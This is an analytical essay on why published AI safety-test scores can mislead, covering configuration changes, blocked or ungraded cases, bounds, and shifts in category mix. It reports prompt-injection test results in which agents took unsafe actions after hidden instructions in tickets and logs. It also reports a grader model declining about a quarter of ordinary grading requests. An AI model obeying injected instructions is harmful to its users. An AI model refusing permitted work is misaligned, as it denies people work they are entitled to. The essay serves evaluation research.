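The change of grader for long conversations about suicide and self-harm may have had a larger effect. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Opus 4.6 originally scored 82%. Using the new graders, Anthropic gave it 64%, with a margin of error of 14 points, and Mythos Preview 94%. Mythos Preview leads by 30 points when both models are scored with the new graders, but by 12 when its score is compared with Opus 4.6's old one. Chance could explain part of Opus 4.6's 18-point fall, since the margin of error suggests that the test was small.

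The Fable 5.1 card gives far more detail about changes to one cybersecurity test, in which an automated attacker tries to obtain help with hacking. Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, improved the isolation of the test environment, switched to a newer model for detecting cheating and standardised on eight runs per model. It then reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 as well as Fable 5.1. Readers can therefore compare the older models' new results with their previous ones to see how much the changes together affected the results.

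### Changes of configuration that look like changes in the model

A new configuration can change a score even when the prompts and the model stay the same. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 both with the claude.ai system prompt and through the API, the interface other companies' software uses.

| Model | Harmless response rate, API without a system prompt | Harmless response rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
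| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

The system prompt cuts Fable 5.1's share of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%. It also reverses the ranking. Fable 5.1 is 1.7 points worse than Opus 5 through the API but 1.0 point better on claude.ai. If a developer published only the API score for the old model and the claude.ai score for the new one, readers would see a gain of 3.2 points. Anthropic avoids this by publishing both scores for both models. The API score is more relevant to a company building its own product without similar instructions, and the claude.ai score is more relevant to someone using the chat service.

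Even the API column mixes settings. Users can't turn off Fable 5.1's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, so Anthropic reports only its results with thinking on. For models that offer a choice, it averages the results with and without thinking. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview scored 98.33% without thinking and 97.35% with it, while Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% either way. If thinking lowered Opus 5's score as much as Mythos Preview's, comparing Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 with thinking on for both would shrink the gap between them from 1.7 points to about 1.2.

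In a test of office tasks, OpenAI measured how often an agent caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak. It ran the tasks with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask the user for approval. The policy is on by default for users. Without it, the rate of harm was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra's rate was therefore lower by 15.4 percentage points without the policy and by 5.0 with it.

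Developers can also choose a different configuration for each model. For malicious coding requests, Anthropic ran models with and without a reminder to check whether a file was malicious, then reported the better score. The published refusal rates are 96.72% for Mythos Preview and 83.31% for Opus 4.6, both without the reminder, and 80.94% for Sonnet 4.6 with it. Anthropic says it did this because it now uses the reminder only on models that benefit from it. But choosing the higher of two noisy results tends to inflate the score. If the reminder had no effect and the two runs had independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the better score would on average be about 0.56 standard errors too high. The same rule applied to all three models, so this inflation is unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's 13-point lead over Opus 4.6.

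The configuration can determine which model answers. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. For the first time, Anthropic counted those answers in its tests of hidden instructions. In one coding test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, but Opus 4.8 supplied 95% of the valid responses. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% fairly measures the product in that test, but it provides little evidence about whether the new model resists attacks better than the old one.

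The same card corrects a labelling error. Anthropic explains that Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" when thinking was on, because the default setting had changed. A ledger based on the old labels would have listed the wrong configuration for those runs.

### Estimating the number of cases

Developers often don't publish how many cases produced a score, but the scores themselves may help readers estimate the number. In the August update, OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations or the margins of error for its Production Benchmarks. Each of the six models scores 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906 on extremism. If each conversation counts once, the smallest set that can produce all three scores has 53 conversations, with three, four and five failures respectively. The fall from 0.943 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.906 for GPT-5.6 Sol would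 then reflect two more failed conversations, which fits OpenAI's statement that the fall is not statistically significant. In a set that small, removing one failed conversation would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1.7 percentage points. Larger sets, such as 106 conversations, could also produce these scores.

Margins of error also give a clue to how many answers were counted. For a failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent answers, the margin is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In the main harmful-request test without a system prompt, Anthropic reports a margin of 0.21 points for Fable 5 and 0.73 for Fable 5.1. With as many answers as Fable 5, Fable 5.1 should have a margin of about 0.27. A margin of 0.73 would imply only about a seventh as many answers. But the margins for disordered eating, one of the areas in the test, imply nearly equal numbers of answers for the two models. The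 0.73 may therefore be an error or come from a different calculation, and the ledger should list it as a question for Anthropic.

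## Accounting for cases that were blocked, unreadable or left ungraded

A test can lose cases even after the developer has sent every prompt to the model. A filter may block the output, the scoring program may fail to find an answer in it, or the grader may decline to give a verdict. If the developer then divides by the remaining cases, the published rate describes only those. That rate can be misleading because the missing cases are rarely a random sample of the test. The reason a case has no grade is usually related to the prompt, the answer or the model.

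| Why the case has no grade | Cases most likely to be missing |
|---|---|
| A filter blocked the output | Answers that looked harmful |
| The scoring program could not read the answer | Answers from models that format their replies unusually |
| The request failed or timed out | Long tasks, or every request to a wrongly configured model |
| The grader declined | Sensitive topics and explicit answers |
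| The model did not attempt the question | Questions the model finds hard |

If a safety score describes the product, blocked outputs belong in the denominator as safe outcomes, but if it describes the model, the developer has to grade the blocked answers. Suppose a model gives 50 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, and a filter blocks 40 of them along with 10 harmless answers. The model's unsafe rate is 5.0%, but users see only 10 unsafe answers, so the product's rate is 1.0%. A developer who drops the 50 blocked cases would publish 10 in 950, or 1.1%, which is close to the product's rate and far below the model's.

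### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by testing ten models on 48,662 questions. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions about the root causes of software vulnerabilities. Both were correct, so it would score 100% if unreadable answers were excluded and 0.2% if they were counted as wrong. Neither score was a good measure of what it knew, and none of the eight benchmarks set out to measure whether models format their answers correctly. When the auditors standardised the prompts and settings and used a language model to extract the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

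In another benchmark, AthenaBench, models rate the severity of vulnerabilities using a standard code. Its scoring program left out the codes it could not read, which affected nine of the ten models. The auditors rescored the same answers, giving each unreadable one the worst possible mark. The nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 percentage points and by as much as 85.4. The whole difference came from how unreadable answers were scored.

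Failed requests can have an equally large effect. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by chance and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

A fault like this makes a model look ignorant in a test of knowledge, but it could make a model look safe in a test of harmful requests, because an error message or an empty reply contains nothing harmful. A safe response rate close to 100% is therefore not enough to show that the test worked. The developer also needs to report how many replies were empty, cut short or unreadable.

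Such faults don't affect all models equally. In one benchmark, a placeholder in the answer template caused problems for only four of the ten models. After the auditors standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Those moves reflect all the changes, including those to prompts and scoring rules, so missing answers explain only some of them. The failure rates are also specific to these cybersecurity tests.

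### Graders that decline to give a verdict

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as graders. In one task, the grader read a medical query from a COVID-19 collection and chose the more relevant of two passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. All three received identical prompts, so the difference came from the graders.

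Sonnet's 1,000 main calls on this task produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the program could not read. A program that counted refusals as unreadable replies would report that Sonnet got the format wrong 41.7% of the time. Without the refusals, the figure is 168 in 751, or 22.4%. Refusals are easily confused with unreadable replies because each provider labels refusals differently, and a program that recognises only one provider's label would miss every refusal from the others.

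The wording of the instructions also affected which verdicts were missing. Sonnet's replies were unreadable 32.7% of the time with one wording and 12.2% with the other. Rewriting a grader's instructions may therefore change which cases have a verdict as well as what the verdicts are.

One remedy is to compare results only on the cases that every grader completed. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for the three Claude models, which left 187 of 250 items. Their estimates of how much rewording affected each grader changed by less than 0.01, so the missing items did not explain the differences between the graders. But this check excludes about a quarter of the items. In a safety test, those could be the most explicit requests and answers, which are also the most likely to be unsafe.

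### Worst-case bounds

A reader who knows how many cases are missing can work out how much they could matter. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts, grades 940 of the answers and finds 47 unsafe. The published rate is 47 in 940, or 5.0%. To find the worst-case bounds:

1. Put the 60 missing cases back, so that the denominator is 1,000.
2. Assume that all 60 were safe. The rate is 47 in 1,000, or 4.7%.
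3. Assume that all 60 were unsafe. The rate is 107 in 1,000, or 10.7%.

If the 940 grades are correct, the true rate for these 1,000 answers is between 4.7% and 10.7%. The difference between the bounds always equals the missing share, here 6.0 points. For a published rate *p* and a missing share *m*, the lower bound is *p*(1 − *m*) and the upper bound is *p*(1 − *m*) + *m*.

The published 5.0% is close to the lower bound because most graded answers were safe, so counting the missing ones as safe changes little. This will be true of most safety tests. When the unsafe rate is low, including the missing cases could raise it much more than lower it.

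The bounds show how much the missing grades could change the result for these prompts. They don't include the chance variation from using these prompts rather than others like them, which a confidence interval covers. A small test with missing cases has both kinds of uncertainty.

Evaluators can also calculate how many of the missing answers would have to be unsafe to change the conclusion. If 6.0% of the previous model's answers were unsafe and none were missing, the new model would match that rate with 60 unsafe answers, 13 more than the developer found. The improvement therefore disappears if 13 of the 60 missing answers, or 22%, were unsafe. That is more than four times the rate among the graded answers. A rate that high would be surprising if a network fault had lost the missing answers, but not if a filter had blocked them.

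For Sonnet's results on the medical task, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated bounds on how often the grader gave the same verdict under both wordings. The outcome was unknown for 130 of the 500 pairs, so the agreement rate could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%. They published this range rather than a single figure that nobody could check.

### Two attack tests that count different cases

Maple and colleagues divide the number of unsafe answers by the number of answers they evaluated. They count an answer as safe if the model clearly refuses, or if it fails to understand a disguised request and replies with something irrelevant. They list such misunderstandings as one possible reason why three large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain prompts. These safe results could disappear as models become more capable and can decode the disguised requests.

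The largest gap in their results is the attack they left out because of the grader's limitation. If each of the twelve attacks supplied the same number of answers, the published 18.65% covers eleven-twelfths of the answers. The rate for all twelve would then be between 17.1%, if the missing attack's rate were 0%, and 25.4%, if it were 100%. Average rates in the reported attack categories ranged from 12.0% to 35.7%. If the missing attack also fell in that range, the overall rate would be between 18.1% and 20.1%. But the grader had trouble with this attack in particular, so it may not resemble the others.

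*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that help run computer networks. The attacks were malicious instructions hidden in material such as support tickets and logs, and the score was the share of completed cases in which the agent took an unsafe action. The score excludes invalid outputs, but the paper reports their number separately, so readers can work out upper and lower bounds on the rate with those cases included.

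| Test of an agent with added safety instructions | Unsafe actions | Published rate | Bounds for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 61 in 238, 2 missing | 25.63% | 25.4% to 26.3% |
| Harmless tasks | 1 in 117, 3 missing | 0.85% | 0.8% to 3.3% |

The missing cases hardly affect the result for the attacks, but they could change the result for the harmless tasks. Without the added instructions, agents took an unsafe action in 2 of 120 harmless tasks, or 1.67%. The instructions appear to halve this rate, but if all three missing outputs were unsafe, the rate would have doubled instead. All five invalid outputs across both tests came from Mistral-7B.

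Shayoni and colleagues repaired formatting mistakes before scoring, so few outputs were missing. About 77% of the outputs from agents with no defence needed repair, and a stricter program that discarded them would have left less than a quarter of those cases. When a defence blocked an action, the researchers scored the safer action that replaced it and kept the case in the denominator. The resulting rates describe the whole system, including its defence.

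### When narrower bounds are justified

Worst-case bounds assume nothing about the missing cases, so they are often too wide to show which of two models is safer. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009), by the economist David Lee, describes a way to narrow them. Lee wanted to know how a training programme affected wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the training could also change who had a job. His method estimates the effect for people who would have had a job with or without the training.

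The method requires comparable groups, either through random assignment or, in an AI test, because both models answer the same prompts. The change being tested must also either only add missing cases or only remove them. If the new model has more missing grades than the old one, every prompt graded for the new model must also be graded for the old one.

Suppose the old model has 980 graded answers to the same 1,000 prompts, and 59 of those answers are unsafe. The new model again has 47 unsafe answers among 940. Under the one-direction condition, the old model's 980 prompts consist of the new model's 940 and 40 others. Those 40 could account for 0 to 40 of the old model's unsafe answers. On the 940 shared prompts, the old model therefore gave between 19 and 59 unsafe answers, a rate of 2.0% to 6.3%, compared with 5.0% for the new model.

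| Method | Prompts covered | Change in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published rates | Each model's own graded prompts | −1.0 point |
| Lee bounds | The 940 with grades for both models | −1.3 to +3.0 points |
| Worst-case bounds | All 1,000 | −3.2 to +4.8 points |

The Lee bounds are about half as wide, but they still don't show whether the new model is safer. They also exclude the 60 prompts for which the new model has no grade.

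The one-direction condition is reasonable when a developer adds rules to a filter on incoming prompts and removes none, because the new filter will still block whatever the old one blocked. It is much less reasonable for unreadable answers, because a new model may fix the format of some answers and break others, and the totals would not show this. The condition can also fail when the developer changes the grader, since the new one may decline to grade answers on different topics.

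Developers with records for each prompt don't need Lee's method, because they can compare the two models directly on the prompts graded for both, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with their graders. The method is more useful to outsiders who have only the totals, and to developers who randomly assign live users to one model or the other, so that no prompt goes to both.

### Estimating the scores of excluded pupils

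Another option is to estimate the missing results from similar cases. Officials tried this with the federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which excludes some pupils with disabilities and some who are still learning English. The excluded share varies between states and years, so part of a state's gain can come from a change in which pupils are counted.

NAEP's *Investigating the Potential Effects of Exclusion Rates on Assessment Results* presents a scenario by Donald McLaughlin, formerly of the American Institutes for Research, that estimates what each state's gain would have been if no pupil had been excluded. McLaughlin assumed that excluded pupils would have done as well as tested pupils with similar disabilities, command of English and backgrounds.

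A hypothetical state shows how this works. It excludes 4% of pupils in the first year and 8% in the second, and the average among tested pupils rises from 238 to 240. If tested pupils similar to the excluded ones score 200 in both years, the averages for all pupils are:

- first year: 0.96 × 238 + 0.04 × 200 = 236.5
- second year: 0.92 × 240 + 0.08 × 200 = 236.8

The gain shrinks from 2 points to 0.3. But a score of 200 may be too high for the excluded pupils. According to NAEP, some of them have such severe disabilities or so little English that no adjustment would let them take part meaningfully. If they would have scored 180, the state's gain becomes a loss of about half a point.

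Changes in exclusion seem to have mattered, at least in some subjects. States that increased exclusion between 2003 and 2005 tended to report larger gains. The correlation was 0.63 in grade 4 reading and 0.40 in grade 8 reading, and 0.48 in grade 4 maths and 0.19 in grade 8 maths. In science, between 2000 and 2005, it was close to zero. A correlation of 0.63 means that changes in exclusion can account statistically for about 40% of the variation in gains between states. It doesn't mean that exclusion produced 40% of any state's gain, and NAEP concludes that exclusion cannot entirely explain the gains.

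States with high exclusion rates in 2005 did not have higher average scores that year (correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.01), so someone who looked only at a single year would have missed the problem. This may be because states differ in many other ways that affect their averages, whereas comparing a state with itself across years removes much of that variation.

NAEP calls such scenarios "somewhat speculative" and warns that the results are not official. For each state, it lists the reported gain, the gain under the scenario and the difference, and it marks states where a gain or loss is statistically significant on only one of the two measures. Developers could do the same for a safety score with missing cases.

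In the example of 1,000 prompts, suppose all 60 missing cases are about weapons and 20% of the graded answers on weapons are unsafe. If the missing cases fail at the same rate, they add 12 unsafe answers and raise the overall rate from 5.0% to 5.9%. This estimate has the same weakness as the one in the NAEP scenario, because the weapons answers that a filter blocks may be worse than those it lets through. A developer that has kept the answers can check the estimate by asking people to grade a random sample of the 60.

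### Messages, conversations and users

A rate can also mislead even when every case has a grade, if readers misunderstand what counts as one case. In its standard tests of harmful requests, OpenAI grades only the model's final response in each conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds longer tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. In these tests the grader checks every response, and the score is the share of responses that break no policy.

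GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913 on self-harm, so 8.7% of its messages broke a policy. The share of conversations with at least one such message could be far higher. If each conversation contained ten messages from the model, 100 conversations would contain 87 violations:

| How the violations fall | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|
| In as few conversations as possible | 9% |
| Independently of one another | 60% |
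| No more than one in each conversation | 87% |

The per-message score cannot distinguish between these possibilities. One dangerous reply may be enough to harm a user at risk of self-harm, so the per-conversation rate is more relevant.

The length of the conversations affects the score too. One violation in five messages gives a score of 80%. If the model then writes 15 harmless messages in the same conversation, the score rises to 95%. Because the simulated user reacts to the model, two models may have conversations of different lengths even when the test starts the same way. A model could therefore score higher just by keeping the conversation going.

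The same card gives GPT-5.5 Instant 0.878 on the standard self-harm test and 0.913 in long conversations. The higher score doesn't mean that the model is safer in long conversations, because the standard test counts final responses to prompts that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, while the other counts every message in a simulated conversation.

The measured rate of a problem can depend heavily on whether users or messages are counted. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that OpenAI estimated signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users but only about 0.01% of messages. Comparing one year's share of users with the next year's share of messages would therefore suggest a roughly sevenfold drop even if nothing had changed.

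The apparent size of an improvement can also depend on the unit. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that, compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main had a 26% lower share of factual claims containing an error and a 44% lower share of responses with at least one major error. These figures also differ in severity, since only the first includes minor errors. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI reports the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one, which makes the two easier to compare. Publishing both is useful because a model can lower its error rate per claim by adding easy facts to its answers, even if just as many answers contain a mistake.

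### Questions that the model declines to answer

Models can remove themselves from a denominator by declining to answer. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions, which OpenAI ran without web access for the GPT-5 card. The card's accuracy and hallucination rates make most sense as shares of all questions. If the remaining questions are ones the model declined, the results are as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions |
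|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |

Wrong answers fell by 49 percentage points as a share of all questions from o4-mini to its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but by only about 22 points as a share of attempted questions. The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o overall, but it was wrong much more often when it answered.

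Even the smaller fall does not mean that gpt-5-thinking-mini can answer more questions correctly than o4-mini. It got slightly fewer right, 22% against 24%. If o4-mini had declined 51 more of every 100 questions, all of which it got wrong, it would have had 24 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Its error rate on attempted questions would have fallen from 76% to 50% without any more correct answers.

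OpenAI describes the change as a significant improvement in abstention, which fits these figures. The model's behaviour really did change, and this helps users who would otherwise have believed a wrong answer. But reports need to give the share of wrong answers alongside the shares of correct answers and abstentions, just as they need to give an over-refusal rate alongside a safe response rate.

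## Separating a changed mix of cases from changed behaviour

Even when every case has a grade, a total score can rise because the test contains more of the cases that models handle well. If a developer publishes the rate for each category and its weight (its share of the total), readers can calculate how much of the rise came from the weights. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955. Demographers needed it to compare death rates between populations with different mixes of ages. For example, a town of pensioners has more deaths per head than a town of students, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both.

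### Kitagawa's formula

A total is the sum of each category's weight multiplied by its rate. If a category's weight changes from *w*₀ to *w*₁ and its rate from *r*₀ to *r*₁, its contribution to the total changes by *w*₁*r*₁ − *w*₀*r*₀. Kitagawa's method splits that change in two:

*w*₁*r*₁ − *w*₀*r*₀ = (*w*₁ − *w*₀) × (*r*₀ + *r*₁)/2 + (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × (*w*₀ + *w*₁)/2

The split is exact, because the mixed terms *w*₀*r*₁ and *w*₁*r*₀ cancel when the right-hand side is multiplied out. Summing the first part over all categories gives the composition effect, and summing the second gives the change within categories, or the behaviour effect.

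In this hypothetical test, the developer reduces the share of weapons prompts and releases a slightly worse model:

| Category | Old weight | Old safe response rate | New weight | New safe response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80% | 98% | 90% | 97% |
| Weapons | 20% | 80% | 10% | 78% |
| Total | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 95.1% |

The total rises by 0.7 points even though the model got worse in both categories, because the mix of cases shifted from weapons to fraud, where the rate is higher. Fraud gains 10 points of weight at an average rate of 97.5%, which adds 9.75 points, and weapons loses 10 points of weight at an average rate of 79%, which removes 7.90, so the composition effect is +1.85 points. Fraud's rate falls by one point at an average weight of 85%, and the weapons rate falls by two points at an average weight of 15%, so the behaviour effect is −1.15 points.

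Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which separates the effect of the change in weights at the old rates (+1.80 here), the effect of the change in rates at the old weights (−1.20), and an interaction from categories where both changed (+0.10). The two-part version splits the interaction equally between the other two effects. This makes little difference here but a large one when a category is new.

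In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (2025), Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the published rates and proportions, so readers can use it without seeing the prompts. Its weakness is that the behaviour effect includes every difference the categories don't capture, such as when easy weapons prompts replace hard ones.

### Simpson's paradox and the SAT

Statisticians use the name Simpson's paradox for cases like this one, in which every group moves one way and the total moves the other. They also use it more loosely when the total moves less, or more, than any of the groups. For example, Wainer (1986) noted in *Minority Contributions to the SAT Score Turnaround* that average scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, had risen since 1980 by 8 points among white pupils and 15 among non-white pupils, but by only 7 overall.

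This could not have happened with fixed weights, because the change in the total would then be a weighted average of the changes in the groups and would lie between 8 and 15 points. A change outside that range shows that the mix changed, even if readers don't know the weights. Here the change of mix must have lowered the total by at least one point. If a fifth of the pupils were non-white, the gains within groups would average 9.4 points, and the change of mix would have lowered the total by 2.4.

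The mix of SAT takers had already affected average scores during the long decline that began in 1963. Citing a 1977 report on the decline by an official advisory panel, the Congressional Budget Office (1986), in *Trends in Educational Achievement*, attributed over half of the drop between 1963 and 1970 to changes in who took the test, but relatively little of the drop after that. Turnbull (1985), in *Student Change, Program Change*, divides the decline the same way. In the 1960s, more teenagers were staying in education, and a larger share of test takers had weak academic skills. Studies of the 1970s found no comparable change and attributed the later decline to a mixture of influences in schools and society.

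Researchers could check the first part of this explanation because they had comparable reading scores for pupils who did not take the SAT. *Changes in the Verbal Abilities of High School Seniors* (Beaton, Hilton and Schrader, 1977) compared final-year pupils in 1960 and 1972. Average reading scores fell about twice as much among SAT takers as among all final-year pupils, which suggests that roughly half of the fall among SAT takers came from changes in who chose to take the test. The average SAT verbal score in the study's samples fell from 474 to 453, and these changes were the largest single cause. Weaker pupils who would have dropped out in 1960 were still in school in 1972, so part of the fall among all final-year pupils also came from a change in who was in the group.

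The size of a composition effect depends on how the analyst divides the cases. Education Week (1987) reported a later Congressional Budget Office analysis of test scores in general, in which the changing ethnic mix of test takers explained at most a fifth to a quarter of the decline. Beaton and colleagues had grouped pupils by ability, which is much more closely related to test scores than ethnicity is. The two analyses cover different tests and years, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, dividing the cases in a safety test by difficulty will usually reveal more than dividing them by topic, because difficulty is more closely related to the results.

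For someone judging safety scores, the most worrying version of the paradox is a stable overall score that hides a decline. Washington Monthly describes an example from Philadelphia, where grade 8 maths scores fell among white, Black and Hispanic pupils between 2013 and 2015 while the city's average stayed the same. Over that period, the share of pupils who were white rose from 16% to 19%, and the share who were Asian, a group whose scores rose, went from 7% to 9%. The share of Black pupils, who had low average scores, fell by five percentage points to 51%.

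A reversal can be real and still explain little. Brookings' *When average isn't good enough* reports that maths scores for American 17-year-olds rose slightly among white, Black and Hispanic pupils between 1992 and 2012, while the overall average dipped by a point. White pupils fell from 75% to 57% of the age group. The Cato Institute's *Do racial disparities explain flat student performance* objects that the reversal does not account for decades of flat results, because white pupils, still the majority, gained only four points in reading and maths and lost six in science. Both can be right, because the change of mix turned a small gain into a small loss, but the gain was small to begin with. Calculating how much of the change came from the mix of pupils and how much from scores within each group settles such arguments better than pointing out that the group and overall trends go in opposite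 directions.

Similar problems arise when researchers pool results from several AI models. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether models that still write well after quantization, a form of compression, also remain safe. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others, so a pooled correlation did not reliably describe any single model. After one kind of compression, Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.5 points higher on a quality measure, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 68 points. Kadadekar calls the differences in correlation between models a direct instance of Simpson's paradox. It is a looser case than the SAT, because the correlations vary in direction between models instead of all running opposite to the pooled result.

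### The new drugs category in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic attributes the 1.43-point gap between Mythos Preview (97.84%) and Opus 4.6 (99.27%) almost entirely to the new drugs category, in which Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

Anthropic does not publish the category's weight, but these figures limit it. The models differ by more than 20 points on drugs, so if the category accounts for no more than the whole 1.43-point gap, its weight is about 7% or less. Even without Anthropic's explanation, the weight could not be above 8.6%, because Mythos Preview's drug failures alone would then add up to more than its overall failure rate of 2.16%. A weight of 7% or less would fit a test in which about 15 topics count equally.

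With a weight, readers can estimate the scores without the new category. Suppose the weight is one fifteenth and the failure rates are exactly 25% and 5%. Drugs then account for 1.67 of Mythos Preview's 2.16 points of failure. The other 0.49 points come from the remaining fourteen-fifteenths of the test, so the failure rate there is 0.53% and the score is about 99.5%. The same calculation gives Opus 4.6 about 99.6%. Other weights give somewhat different results:

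| Assumed weight of drugs | Mythos Preview without drugs | Opus 4.6 without drugs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.45 points |
| One sixteenth | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.19 points |
| One fifteenth | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.10 points |

Opus 4.6's small lead in these rows depends on the assumed failure rates. Rates of 28% and 4% would also fit Anthropic's description, and with a weight of one sixteenth they would put Mythos Preview slightly ahead on the other topics, 99.6% to 99.5%. The published figures therefore don't establish which model is safer outside the drugs category, but the difference is probably small. Anthropic's harder test, which is in English and has no drugs prompts, also suggests a small difference. Mythos Preview scored 99.14% and Opus 4.6 scored 99.19%, each with a margin of error of 0.11 points.

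The 1.43-point gap reflects a real difference in behaviour, because Anthropic ran both models on the same cases. The weights were therefore identical, and the composition effect is zero. Mythos Preview gave more harmful answers about drugs, and the weights determine how much of that difference appears in the total. Without the drug category, the gap would have been a fraction of a point, and readers would have missed a difference of more than 20 points on that topic. If drugs had made up half the test, the gap would have been about 10 points. For someone deploying the model where users ask about drugs, the category's own rate is more useful than the total.

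Comparing scores from before and after the category was added is harder. Suppose again that the weight is one sixteenth and the failure rates on drugs are exactly 25% and 5%. Opus 4.6 would fail on 0.45% of a test without drugs, and Mythos Preview fails on 2.16% of the test with them. Kitagawa's three-part version divides the increase of 1.71 points as follows:

| Source of the increase in failures | Points |
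|---|---|
| Adding drugs prompts, at Opus 4.6's failure rates | 0.28 |
| Different behaviour on the original topics | 0.19 |
| Interaction: the larger difference between the models on the added topic | 1.24 |

Most of the increase is interaction, so the result depends on how the interaction is divided between the mix and behaviour. The two-part formula splits it evenly and attributes 0.90 points to the mix and 0.81 to behaviour. A bridge run of Opus 4.6 on the new test attributes only 0.28 points to the test and 1.43 to the difference between the models. The bridge run is more useful here because it compares the two models on everything the test now covers. The even split has no special meaning when a category goes from nothing to one sixteenth of the test.

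In the actual cards, Opus 4.6's score fell from 99.64% to 99.27% when Anthropic changed the test. A drugs category with a weight of one sixteenth and a 5% failure rate would have lowered it to 99.35%, which accounts for 0.29 of the 0.37 points. The remaining 0.08 is about the same as the later score's margin of error, 0.07. But 5% is the upper limit of what Anthropic reports for Opus 4.6, and if the failure rate was lower, other changes to the test would have to explain more of the fall.

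### Seven languages with equal weight

The card also gives harmless response rates by language:

| Language | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.64% | 98.37% | 0.73 points |
| Russian | 97.97% | 99.20% | 1.23 points |
| French | 97.78% | 99.16% | 1.38 points |
| Korean | 98.01% | 99.51% | 1.50 points |
| Hindi | 98.06% | 99.59% | 1.53 points |
| Arabic | 97.90% | 99.71% | 1.81 points |
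| Chinese | 97.53% | 99.36% | 1.83 points |

The published totals match the plain averages of these rates, so each language has a weight of one seventh. Equal weights are reasonable for giving every language equal attention, but few products have equal numbers of users in all seven. For a company whose users write only in English, the gap is 0.73 points, about half of the published 1.43. If English had 70% of the weight and the other languages split the rest equally, the gap would be 0.98.

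The gap between the two models is smaller in English mainly because Opus 4.6 does worse in English than in the other languages. Opus 4.6 failed on 1.63% of English prompts and an average of 0.58% in the other languages, while Mythos Preview failed on 2.36% and 2.1%. Anthropic doesn't report margins of error for individual languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, the margin on the gap between the models in English would be roughly 0.4 points, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

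Opus 4.6 is ahead in every language, so it stays ahead however the languages are weighted, by between 0.73 and 1.83 points. This makes the comparison more robust than the one without drugs.

The choice of languages also affects the over-refusal rate. Mythos Preview's rate of refusing harmless requests was lower than Opus 4.6's by 0.65 points overall, 0.36 in English and 1.05 in Hindi. A test in English alone would have shown about half of both the decline in safety and the improvement in over-refusal.

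Adding languages between two cards would create a composition effect. If one card had tested Opus 4.6 only in English and the next had tested it in all seven languages, Opus 4.6's score would have risen from 98.37% to 99.27% without any change in the model. Comparing the English-only score with Mythos Preview's 97.84% would make the new model look 0.53 points worse instead of 1.43.

### Merged categories and unpublished weights

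OpenAI reports a separate score for each category of its Production Benchmarks but no weights and no overall score. These are the results in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, where an asterisk marks a statistically significant change:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 |
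| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1* |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4* |

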